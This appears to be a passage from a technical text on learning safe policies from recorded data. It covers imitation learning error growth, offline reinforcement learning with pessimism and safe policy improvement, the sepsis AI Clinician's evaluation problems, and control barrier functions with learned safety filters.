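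### Checks outside the recordings

The recordings can reveal that two effects usually occur together, or that a sensor's readings jump about for no reason. For other assumptions the user needs evidence from elsewhere:

| Assumption | Why the recordings are not enough | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor's error rate is below a known limit | a real variation can look the same as an error | have a person verify a random sample; 299 correct readings in a row make a rate above 1% unlikely |
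| An attacker has altered at most $r$ trajectories | invented runs can look genuine | restrict access, keep separate copies, sign each recording when it is made |
| An action has only the recorded kinds of outcome | rare failures may be absent | ask engineers how the equipment can fail, and whether one fault can affect several parts |
| The actions still work as they did | old recordings describe old equipment | inspect the equipment, keep maintenance records, test it in a workshop |

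A workshop test is trial and error in a place where a failure does no harm. If a gripper slips 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one slip in 59 trial lifts is about 95%. The company has to repeat the test regularly, since a gripper that passes in March may be worn out by June.

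## Policies learned from recorded behaviour

An action model lists lifting as a separate action with a definite result, so a company can test a gripper in a workshop. Many learning programs have no action model and learn a policy directly from the recordings, such as one that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Nobody has to name the facts that matter, which is a great advantage in tasks like driving. But the safety proof for action models does not apply to these policies, because it compares learned preconditions and effects with the true ones, and the policies contain neither. Their guarantees instead concern how often a policy goes wrong, or how much it achieves on average.

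*Imitation learning* copies the demonstrator. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards and tries to do better.

### How one wrong step leads to many

Suppose a driver keeps to the same lane throughout each run, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. From the recordings, a program learns the policy "stay in the lane you were in a moment ago", except that at each step it changes lanes by mistake with probability ε. On the recordings this policy looks excellent, because the previous lane is always the driver's. When the policy itself drives, one mistake puts the truck in the wrong lane, and the policy then keeps it there until another mistake brings it back. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of steps in the wrong lane is

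$$\frac{T+1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes this formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen. With ε at 0.1%, it gives 4.7 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 17.7 in a run of 200. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, these would be 0.1 and 0.2.

This growth is close to the worst possible, since *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives an upper limit that grows with the square of the number of steps. The argument is short for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the learned policy chooses wrongly at step $t$ in the states the demonstrator visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances.

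1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would have done. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. After that, the policy may be in states that no recording contains, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. One first mistake therefore leads to at most $T$ wrong steps.
3. The expected number of wrong steps is at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t T = \epsilon T^2$.

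For a system that must not fail even once, the bound that matters most in this argument is the one on the chance of making any mistake at all. A nanobot that injects a drug into the wrong tissue has failed, however well it behaves afterwards. That chance is at most $\epsilon T$, which is 10% for 100 steps when $\epsilon$ is 0.1%.

### Why DAgger needs the learner to act

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, addresses the cause of the problem by training the policy on the states that it reaches itself. The program first learns a policy from the expert's runs. That policy then takes control, the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches, and the program adds these answers to its data and learns again. After enough rounds, the expected loss compared with the expert is roughly $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most extra loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes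 over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$.

In a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were all similar. A policy trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds of training, each one lap long. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting unstuck.

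With DAgger, the policy improved by learning from its own mistakes. The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a real truck would have had to fail several times before its policy became reliable. Letting the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds reduces the number of falls, but the policy still has to reach the states where it needs correction. A system that must not fail therefore cannot use DAgger unless it can practise in a sufficiently accurate simulator.

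### When the length of the task doesn't matter

Offline imitation can do much better than $\epsilon T^2$ suggests. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that does not depend on the number of steps, because it counts whole runs instead.

In the simplest case, the program has a finite list $\Pi$ of candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and each always chooses the same action in the same state. It picks any candidate that agrees with every recorded step. As with inadequate action models, each new recording makes it less likely that a bad candidate survives. After $n$ recordings, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy departs from the demonstrator in at most a share

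$$\eta = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

of runs. With a million candidates and δ at 5%, about 16,800 recordings bring this share down to 0.1%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The earlier bound is still correct. But a longer run contains more steps at which a bad candidate can disagree with the demonstrator, so the same number of recordings leaves a smaller error per step.

The general version of the result bounds the loss of reward by an amount proportional to $R \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward of a run. $R$ is one if a run is scored only as a success or failure, but if every step earns a reward, $R$ usually grows with the length of the task, and so does the bound.

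Apart from the number of candidates, this guarantee looks much like the one for a safe action model, but the two differ in what happens on the remaining share of jobs. A planner with a safe model finds no plan for those jobs, so the truck stays parked. An imitating policy chooses an action in every state, even where the recordings don't determine what the demonstrator would do, and it gives no warning when this happens.

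The list also has to contain the demonstrator's policy. Sriraman and colleagues say it often doesn't, because a human demonstrator sees or feels things that the robot's sensors miss. For example, a policy that uses only a camera can't copy a driver who slows down on hearing a noise from the engine.

Suppose drivers take a wrong action in a share $q$ of steps, and the program should learn what they would do without these slips. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to $(1-q)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and that in the worst case no offline method avoids this kind of growth. With slips in 5% of steps, the factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. Intuitively, this is because hardly any long run is free of slips. A learner that can act and ask the drivers about the states it reaches needs a number of rounds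 that grows at most with the square of $T$.

They also trained language models to add 31 numbers (keeping only the remainder after division by seven) and to solve school mathematics problems. The online method did much better than offline imitation when the teacher was noisy, and about equally well when the teacher was clean. A delivery company that cannot learn online would therefore benefit from having drivers mark their own mistakes, so that the program can leave them out.

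### Steering angles

Counting wrong actions works for discrete choices such as "load" and "unload", but not for continuous ones such as steering. If the driver turns the wheel by 12.3 degrees and the policy turns it by 12.31, the policy's action counts as wrong, and this will happen at practically every step. We need to know instead whether such small errors stay small.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that they may not, and they illustrate the difficulty with a one-dimensional system. Let $x_t$ be a truck's distance from the centre line and $u_t$ the steering correction, and suppose that

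$$x_{t+1} = \xi \rho\, x_t + u_t$$

where $\rho$ is 1.1 and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. With +1, an uncorrected truck drifts further away on the same side, while with −1 it swings from side to side in growing arcs. The two cases need opposite corrections. But the expert always drives exactly on the centre line, where $x_t = 0$, so the recordings are the same in both cases.

If the learned policy applies the correction $u_t = kx_t$, each step multiplies the distance by $\rho + k$ in one case and by $k - \rho$ in the other. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.1 or more. An error of one millimetre can then grow to 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100.

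In this small example, a cleverer policy could remember its last positions and work out the sign of $\xi$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in systems with enough dimensions no such trick works. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that the best method makes on the expert's own states after $n$ recordings, the error in use is, for some system and up to a constant factor, at least

$$\min\{2^T \varepsilon_n,\ 1\}$$

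for any offline method. Twenty steps multiply the error by about a million. This happens even though the expert keeps the system steady and both the expert and the system respond smoothly to small changes.

The error can also grow exponentially in a system that settles down when nobody touches the controls. For policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, one proof gives a growth factor of $1.05^T$ after $T$ steps, or about 130 after 100 steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. In the accompanying simulation of such a system, random steering did better than every policy that had learned from the expert. As training went on, the learned policy's error on unseen recordings fell while its error in use rose, so testing only on recordings would have favoured a later, worse version.

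The proof relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A learner given that knowledge can consider only policies that keep the system steady, though finding one may take a lot of computation. In steering, as in the truck domain, the learner can use a model of the actions to rule out policies that it could not rule out from the recordings alone.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices in robotics also prevent the exponential growth:

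- **Action chunking.** The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. This works if the system is stable by itself, because small errors then die away during each chunk instead of provoking new corrections. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller already steers them to the position that the policy requests.
- **Noise injection.** The demonstrator's commands receive small random disturbances while the demonstrator is acting, so the recordings show how to get back from slightly wrong positions. This also works for systems that are not stable by themselves, as long as the demonstrator can keep them steady.

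With noise injection, the learner doesn't need to act or query an expert. On a simulated walking robot, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger, which suffered from the poor runs of its early policies. But the demonstrator has to drive with disturbed steering, and so takes back part of the risk. That may be acceptable for an experienced driver in an empty yard, but much less so during surgery.

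### An unrecorded action that looks good

Imitation can't make a delivery service better than its drivers. Offline reinforcement learning tries to, by estimating how much reward each action will bring and choosing the action with the highest estimate. This makes *coverage* crucial. One way to measure it compares how often the new policy $\pi$ would be in state $s$ and take action $a$, written $d^\pi(s,a)$, with how often this combination appears in the recordings, $\mu(s,a)$:

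$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If $C^\pi$ is 10, anything the new policy would do appears in the recordings at least a tenth as often as the policy would do it. $C^\pi$ is infinite if the policy would do something that no recording contains.

Suppose a truck can take a 20-kilometre main road or a 5-kilometre road with a weak bridge, which drivers have always avoided. On all recorded roads, the reward was 100 minus the distance, so the program learns this rule, gives the main road 80 points and the bridge 95, and chooses the bridge. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the truck would try the bridge once and the collapse would correct the estimate, but a program that learns offline gets no such correction. The error also spreads, because any earlier decision that leads towards the bridge now seems to be worth 95 points too.

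Even estimates that are correct on average cause this problem, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. If each unrecorded action has an independent 50% chance of being overrated enough to look better than the best recorded one, then with ten unrecorded actions the program will prefer one of them with probability $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%.

### Pessimism

A program can protect itself by subtracting a penalty from each estimate, larger where there are fewer recordings. Researchers call this *pessimism*, and it is the subject of *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Suppose now that drivers have crossed the bridge a few times, and that the reward is one for a successful trip and zero otherwise. A standard formula gives penalties that are large enough for both roads at once with 95% probability:

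| Road | Recorded trips | Successful | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 400 | 90% | 7 points | 83% |
| Bridge | 4 | 100% | 74 points | 26% |

The pessimistic program takes the main road. An action with no recordings gets the largest possible penalty, so its score is zero.

The guarantee follows from three inequalities. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, $\hat Q(a)$ the estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ the penalty, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than its penalty. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest score and $a$ is any other, then

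$$Q(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat Q(a) - \Gamma(a) \ \ge\ Q(a) - 2\Gamma(a)$$

The program therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(a)$ compared with $a$. For tasks with several steps, the same reasoning, applied from the last step backwards, gives

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\hat\pi} \ \le\ 2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_\pi\big[\Gamma_t(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the average total reward of any policy $\pi$ that we want to compare with the learned one, $\hat\pi$. The penalties now also have to cover errors in predicting the next state.

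The average on the right is over the states and actions of $\pi$, not those of the learned policy. To do nearly as well as a good driver, the program therefore needs recordings of what a good driver does, but not of every mistake a truck could make. In the table, if the main road is the better choice, the program loses at most 15 percentage points. If the bridge is better, the limit is 148 points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100.

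A pessimistic program, like a safe action model, treats what the recordings don't show as dangerous. But if every road is bad, the pessimistic program still takes the one that seems least bad, unless somebody adds a rule that the truck must stay where it is when no road reaches a minimum score.

### Can a better estimator replace the missing recordings?

Even a very good neural network cannot, in general, estimate the value of the bridge correctly without recordings of it. Suppose the main road is worth 0.5 and the program knows that the bridge is worth either 1 or 0, so one of its two candidate value functions is exactly right. No real network comes with that guarantee. The program still cannot tell which candidate is right, because the recordings contain only the main road.

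If the program chooses the bridge with probability $p$, it loses $(1-p)/2$ on average when the bridge is sound and $p/2$ when it is weak. At least one of these losses is 0.25 or more, whatever $p$ is. More recordings of the main road can't lower this bound, because they look the same whether the bridge is sound or weak.

Full coverage of the demonstrator's behaviour isn't always enough either. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds for continuous actions also apply to offline reinforcement learning, even if the program knows the reward for every state and action. In their examples, the demonstrator's policy is the best one, and the recordings cover it as well as recordings can. A program can learn the demonstrator's actions on the recorded states to within a small average error, but its error in use still grows exponentially because that error depends on how the system behaves just beside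 the recorded path.

### Not much worse than before

A hospital or a delivery company usually has a policy already, namely whatever its staff do now. It may be content with a promise that the new policy is no worse. Thomas and colleagues developed a method for this called *high-confidence policy improvement*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the recordings into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a promising new policy.
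3. Use the other part to calculate a lower limit on the new policy's average reward, which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Adopt the new policy only if this limit is above the old policy's average. Otherwise keep the old one.

The difficulty is in estimating what a new policy would achieve from runs of the old one. A common way is to give each recorded run a weight, which says how much more likely the run's actions would have been under the new policy:

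$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose drivers take the side road at 10% of junctions, and the new policy always takes it. On a route with three junctions, only one recorded run in a thousand took the side road every time. That run gets a weight of 1,000 and all the others get zero. The weighted average is correct in the long run but extremely unstable. The lower limit will therefore be very low, and the company will keep the old policy.

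*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) takes a more economical approach, SPIBB, which changes the old policy only where there is enough evidence. The program sets aside every combination of state and action with fewer than a chosen number of recordings, $N_\wedge$. There it copies the old policy, and it optimises the rest. With a threshold of ten, one junction might look like this:

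| Road | Recorded trips | Successful | Old policy | Highest estimate | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 345 | 90% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Side road | 150 | 96% | 30% | 0% | 99% |
| Bridge | 5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |

A program that picks the route with the highest estimate sends every truck over the bridge based on only five trips. SPIBB moves traffic from the main road to the side road and keeps the bridge's share at 1%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can reduce the use of a set-aside action that looks bad, but can never increase it. This variant did better in experiments, but only the stricter version has a proof of safety.

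Under the SPIBB theorem, the new policy's average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a margin ζ below the old policy's. A higher threshold makes the evidence behind each change more reliable but allows fewer changes. The 2019 paper uses a threshold of ten because it seemed the best compromise in its experiments. But with only ten trips, the standard 95% interval for a single success rate extends 43 percentage points in each direction, so theory alone wouldn't justify much confidence in the result.

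"Safe" here means about as good as the old policy. If the old policy sends one truck in a hundred over a weak bridge, the strict version of SPIBB will keep sending one in a hundred over it. A company whose drivers never use dangerous roads can be reassured that the new policy won't use them either.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

A company that needs an absolute failure rate, not a comparison, can test the finished policy. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, it needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 2,995, independent runs without a failure, by the same calculation as for aircraft models. If one run fails, it needs about 4,740 runs in total with no second failure. The company should decide on the length of the test beforehand.

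These have to be runs of the new policy. Three thousand perfect runs by human drivers certify the drivers, not a program that has learned from them. The company can use an old run only if the driver happened to do what the new policy would have done at every step. Suppose the drivers choose the new policy's action 90% of the time in every state:

| Steps per run | Old runs that match throughout | Recordings needed for 2,995 matches |
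|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 3,300 |
| 10 | 35% | about 8,600 |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 580,000 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 113 million |

Recordings can replace a test for short tasks, but for long ones somebody has to let the new policy act 3,000 times. If its failure rate is one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those runs will fail. The company could have a person supervise each run and step in when needed, which is often the best solution for trucks. It could also run the policy in the background and compare its choices with the driver's, but this shows only where the two disagree, not what the policy's choices would have led to.

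### Sepsis

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who develop septic shock die in hospital. Doctors traditionally give fluids into a vein until the patient stops improving, and then give *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sepsis suits the method because doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments, so copying them isn't enough.

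In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from data on 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis in Boston. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and learned a dose of both treatments for each state.

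The policy's developers evaluated it on records of patients they had not used for learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have suggested. It concludes from this that such systems exceed the lifetime experience of human doctors "by many-fold" in improving outcomes.

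That conclusion doesn't follow, because doctors choose doses according to how ill a patient is. Imagine 1,000 patients with mild sepsis and 1,000 with severe sepsis. The dose has no effect on anyone, 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones die, and the program always recommends a low dose:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the recommended low dose | 900 | 200 | 90 + 80 | 15% |
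| Doctor gave a high dose | 100 | 800 | 10 + 320 | 37% |

Following the recommendation seems to more than halve mortality, even though it has no effect. Comparing only patients in the same state removes part of this bias. But 750 states can't capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside, such as the patient's appearance or a relative's account, which may never be entered in the database.

Coverage is also thin. If each patient contributes 15 blocks of four hours, and the program distinguishes five levels of each drug, including zero, there are about 256,000 recorded decisions for 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, or roughly 14 each. But the decisions are unevenly spread. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, which studied similar policies, found that doctors gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. At that rate, each combination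 that includes a vasopressor would have fewer than three recorded decisions on average. The same study found that doctors gave no treatment at all in about 25% of cases and that every learned policy did so less often. Some of the more aggressive treatments these policies choose may be the ones with the fewest records.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a model that predicted, with 77.8% accuracy, how much fluid patients on vasopressors would need on their second day. Researchers can check such a prediction against patient records, but they can't check a recommendation to give a different dose this way, because the records don't show what would have happened if the patient had received it.

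Only a *prospective* study, which follows patients after the system has made its recommendations, can show whether the recommendations help. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published trial showing that patients live longer when doctors follow the AI Clinician. The experiment with explanations gave doctors 24 patient scenarios and studied their prescriptions, so it measured whether doctors changed their decisions, not whether the changes would help patients. An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, described a different learned policy for fluids as having limited clinical use for lack of prospective tests, although mortality was lowest among patients who had received close to the recommended amount. The AI Clinician's clinical use seems limited for the same reason.

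### Good on average

Even a successful trial would establish only that patients do better on average. A policy can achieve that and still be worse for some of them. Suppose a company delivers 90% of its packages in town and 10% in the mountains:

| | Town | Mountains | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 89% | 100% | 90% |
| New policy succeeds | 100% | 50% | 95% |

With enough recordings, high-confidence policy improvement would approve the new policy because it does better on average, even though it does worse for customers in the mountains. The company could require an improvement for each group, but it would need to know the groups beforehand and have enough recordings of each.

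An average failure rate also doesn't identify which jobs will fail. A policy that fails on one job in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 jobs, and it gives no warning before starting a job that will fail. With a safe action model, the planner might find no plan for 50 of the same 1,000 jobs, which is a much lower success rate, but the company knows which 50 they are before any truck leaves and can send a driver.

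No sepsis treatment plan is certain to work, because the same dose can help one patient and not another whose records look identical. Doctors therefore have to choose treatments by their probability of success. Deliveries on familiar roads come much closer to meeting the assumptions of a safe action model, so a delivery company that settles for good average performance gives up a guarantee it could have had.

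## Guarantees of staying out of forbidden states

An engineer can't guarantee that a truck driven by a policy learned from camera images will complete every delivery, but may be able to guarantee that it never hits anything. The engineer defines this guarantee by listing the *forbidden states*, such as those in which the truck touches another vehicle, and requiring the policy to stay out of them. The requirement doesn't include making the delivery, so a truck that never leaves the depot meets it. A safe action model guarantees more, because every plan made with it also reaches the goal.

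For some systems, stopping is itself a failure. A truck in a depot can park safely, but an aircraft on its final approach cannot stop. The pilot can break off the landing and try again only while there is fuel. A surgical robot that has clamped an artery can't freeze either, because the tissue beyond the clamp will die.

An engineer can allow for this by adding "in the air without fuel" or "clamped for more than 20 minutes" to the forbidden states. The aircraft must then land before its fuel runs out to stay out of the forbidden states, so avoiding harm requires finishing the task. If the engineer leaves out the fuel condition, a policy that circles above the airport will count as safe until the engines stop.

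### Average, probability and zero

Suppose a run costs one point for every step that the system spends in a forbidden state, and let $C$ be the total for the run. An engineer can limit $C$ in three ways:

| Limit | Formula | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| On the average | $E[C] \le \kappa$ | a few very bad runs, if the others are good |
| On the probability | $\Pr(C > 0) \le \delta$ | a violation of any length in a share δ of runs |
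| Zero | $C = 0$ in every run | no violation |

Most research on safe offline reinforcement learning limits the average cost, as Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) do in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An average is easier to work with because costs add up over a run just as rewards do, so existing learning methods need little change. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) instead requires the cost to remain zero.

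Suppose each step in a forbidden state adds one point, and the limit is an average of five points per run. One policy keeps the truck in its lane in 99 runs out of 100 and drives it against oncoming traffic for 400 steps in the remaining run. It meets the limit because it averages four points. Another policy touches a line at the edge of the road for six steps in every run and never does anything worse, but it fails because it averages six.

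A small enough limit on the average $E[C]$ does limit the probability of a violation. Any violation adds at least one point to $C$, so $\Pr(C>0)$ can't exceed $E[C]$. If the average is at most 0.001, the probability of a violation in a run is at most 1 in 1,000. A limit of five doesn't restrict the probability, which can't exceed one anyway.

Chemingui and colleagues also state their limit for a *discounted* total, in which later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$). However, they test their policies with undiscounted costs.

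### A braking car

A *control barrier function* turns a limit of zero into a rule for choosing the next action. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall and moving towards it at $v$ metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second every second. Requiring $d \ge 0$ is not enough, because a car ten metres from the wall at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed but can no longer stop in time.

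1. **Find a function that is non-negative exactly where the car can still stop.** The stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, so the function is $B = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after full braking. The states with $B \ge 0$ form the *safe set*.
2. **Limit how fast $B$ may fall.** The rule is $\dot B \ge -kB$, where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the wall, $B$ may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, where $B = 0$, it may not fall at all.
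3. **Turn this into a limit on the controls.** If $a$ is the car's acceleration, then $\dot B = -v - va/b$, and the rule becomes $a \le b\,(kB/v - 1)$ for a moving car.
4. **Correct the driving policy only where necessary.** If the policy requests an acceleration within the limit, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car uses the closest permitted value.

With $b = 5$, $k = 0.5$ and a speed of 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres:

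| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (keep the speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The proof that the car never hits the wall has two parts. First, the car always has a permitted action inside the safe set, because full braking keeps $B$ constant. Second, if the car obeys the rule at every moment, then $B(t) \ge B(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so $B$ never becomes negative.

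This works for any driving policy, including one learned by imitation that has no guarantee of its own. Engineers call the correction in step 4 a *safety filter*. When there are several controls, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted combination closest to the policy's choice. For the circling aircraft, $B$ could be the minutes of fuel left minus the minutes to the nearest runway. Circling reduces $B$, and when $B$ reaches zero, the filter permits only the direct route to that runway.

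The guarantee depends on $b$ being correct. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only two metres per second every second, so the car needs 100 metres to stop from the same speed. At 60 metres from the wall, a filter that still uses the old value calculates $B = 20$ and permits gentle braking. Even with full braking from that point, the car hits the wall at more than 12 metres per second.

### Learning the barrier from recordings

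School physics gives the barrier function for a car and a wall, but nobody has such a formula for a walking robot. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train a neural network to approximate one from recorded runs. The user still has to supply a function $\ell(x)$ that measures how far a state $x$ is from being forbidden, such as the distance to the wall, and that is negative in forbidden states. The barrier then has to satisfy

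$$B(x_t) = \min\big\{\,\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\,\big\}$$

where $u$ is the action. $B$ is therefore the smallest margin that the system will have from now on if it always acts as well as possible. In a recorded crash, the last state has a negative margin. The formula passes this value back to earlier states until it reaches one where braking would still have helped. (The paper's explanation calls a state safe if its successor is safe *or* the state itself is not forbidden. The formula, being a minimum, requires both.)

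The formula requires the best of all actions, but the recordings show only what the drivers did. To avoid having the network guess the results of other actions, Tayal and colleagues use *expectile regression*, which penalises estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high. Suppose that in one state, half the drivers brake and keep a margin of ten metres, while the other half don't brake and end up with −10. The ordinary average of these margins is zero. At an expectile level of 0.9, where low estimates are penalised nine times as much as high ones, the result is +8, which is close to what a driver who brakes can achieve.

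This is reasonable as long as the drivers' actions cause the difference. But if all the drivers brake and half of them hit ice, the estimate is still +8, even though half the cars crash. Tayal and colleagues choose expectiles partly because they are less sensitive than a strict maximum to rare lucky outcomes, but this doesn't help if lucky outcomes are common.

Applying the filter also requires a model of how the system's controls change its state. Tayal and colleagues train a second network to predict these changes and use it only while the system is running.

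Their clearest test is a simulated vehicle that has to avoid a round obstacle. It drives at a fixed speed and can only steer, so it can't avoid a collision by stopping. The data came from 1,500 runs with random steering. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but in a real yard somebody would have had to crash a lot of vehicles. The table shows the share of 500 test episodes without a collision, averaged over five repetitions:

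| Controller | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% |
| Imitation with the V-OCBF filter | 98.3% |
| The same filter with the vehicle's true equations of motion | 99.5% |
| A barrier trained on predictions from the second network | 94.6% |

The filter is a great improvement, but with a failure rate of 1.7%, the chance of 40 runs without a collision is only about 50%. Most of the remaining failures probably come from errors in the predicted motion, since using the true equations lowers the failure rate to 0.5%. The learned barrier is probably also slightly wrong somewhere, because some failures remain even with those equations.

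Tayal and colleagues say that their learned barrier is "not a formally verified certificate". Their proof covers a single step, and repeating it covers a whole run, but it assumes an exact barrier and exact equations of motion. A neural network trained on a finite number of recordings provides neither. When no available control satisfies their filter's rule, the filter can break the rule at a high penalty, so it always returns an action, even when it can't find a safe one. Such violations were rare in their experiments.

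If we knew that the network never overestimates $B$ by more than three metres, the system could stay in the true safe set by keeping a three-metre reserve, as long as some control always preserved that reserve. But we only know from training that the error is small on average over the recorded states, and one large error near the edge of the safe set can make a safety filter fail.

A learner also needs information about which states are forbidden. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* considers recordings that contain no unsafe states, so it also gives the learner a description of the constraint. Stern and Juba's learner needs no such description because it forbids every action that the recordings don't prove to be possible.

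### A safety margin from 99 runs

*Conformal prediction* is a way to find such a reserve without knowing anything about the network. The user collects new runs, measures the network's largest overestimate in each, and sorts these errors by size.

Suppose there are 99 runs, and the largest error in any of them is three metres. If the next run comes from the same source, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest error of all. The chance that the next run exceeds three metres is therefore at most 1%. In general, the next error is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of $n$ recorded ones with probability at least

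$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

This bound holds for any network and any source of runs, even with a finite number of runs. However, it is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the user could have collected. A particular set may be unrepresentative, and there is about a 5% chance that more than 3% of future runs will exceed the largest error in that set ($0.97^{99} \approx 0.049$).

The argument assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 100 runs is equally likely. A new policy usually violates this assumption because it takes the system to different states. Suppose the network's error exceeds three metres on ice and nowhere else, and human drivers meet ice in 1% of their runs. If a new policy takes a shorter road that is icy in 20% of runs, the three-metre reserve is too small in 20% of its runs. Even adding the reserve to the safety filter changes how the car drives, and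 therefore which states it visits.

The user can repeat the measurement with runs of the new policy, but those runs must take place before the bound applies. Reweighting the old runs avoids this, but it fails where they contain little relevant data. Tayal and colleagues mention conformal prediction only as future work, so their results don't include a bound of this kind.

### Simulated robots and recorded costs

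Researchers usually compare methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of safe and unsafe runs recorded in three simulators. The tasks include steering a small robot to a goal past hazards, flying a drone within a speed limit, and driving a car in traffic. A policy counts as safe on a task if its average cost per test run is within the limit.

Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each point of cost. The program chooses among five penalty sizes from zero to five. After every ten small policy updates, it adjusts how often it uses each size, favouring larger penalties while the policy exceeds the cost limit. With a limit of five points, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all eight tasks. The accompanying proof covers a version that combines the policies from every round, whereas the program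 in the experiments keeps only the last one.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to barrier functions. Its program, FOCAL, estimates for each state whether any policy could still avoid all future violations. If so, it trains the policy to increase the reward, and otherwise to reduce the violation. While running, it generates several possible actions, discards those it predicts to be unsafe, and takes the best remaining one. If it predicts that all of them are unsafe, it takes the least dangerous. FOCAL stayed within the limits on all 26 tasks, although Keswani and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures average cost, not violations in individual states.

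*DexDICE* (2026) presents a method that learns from ten high-reward runs, ten safe runs and a large set of recordings without rewards or costs. Its average cost was within the limit for each of the three groups of tasks, but it exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 individual tasks.

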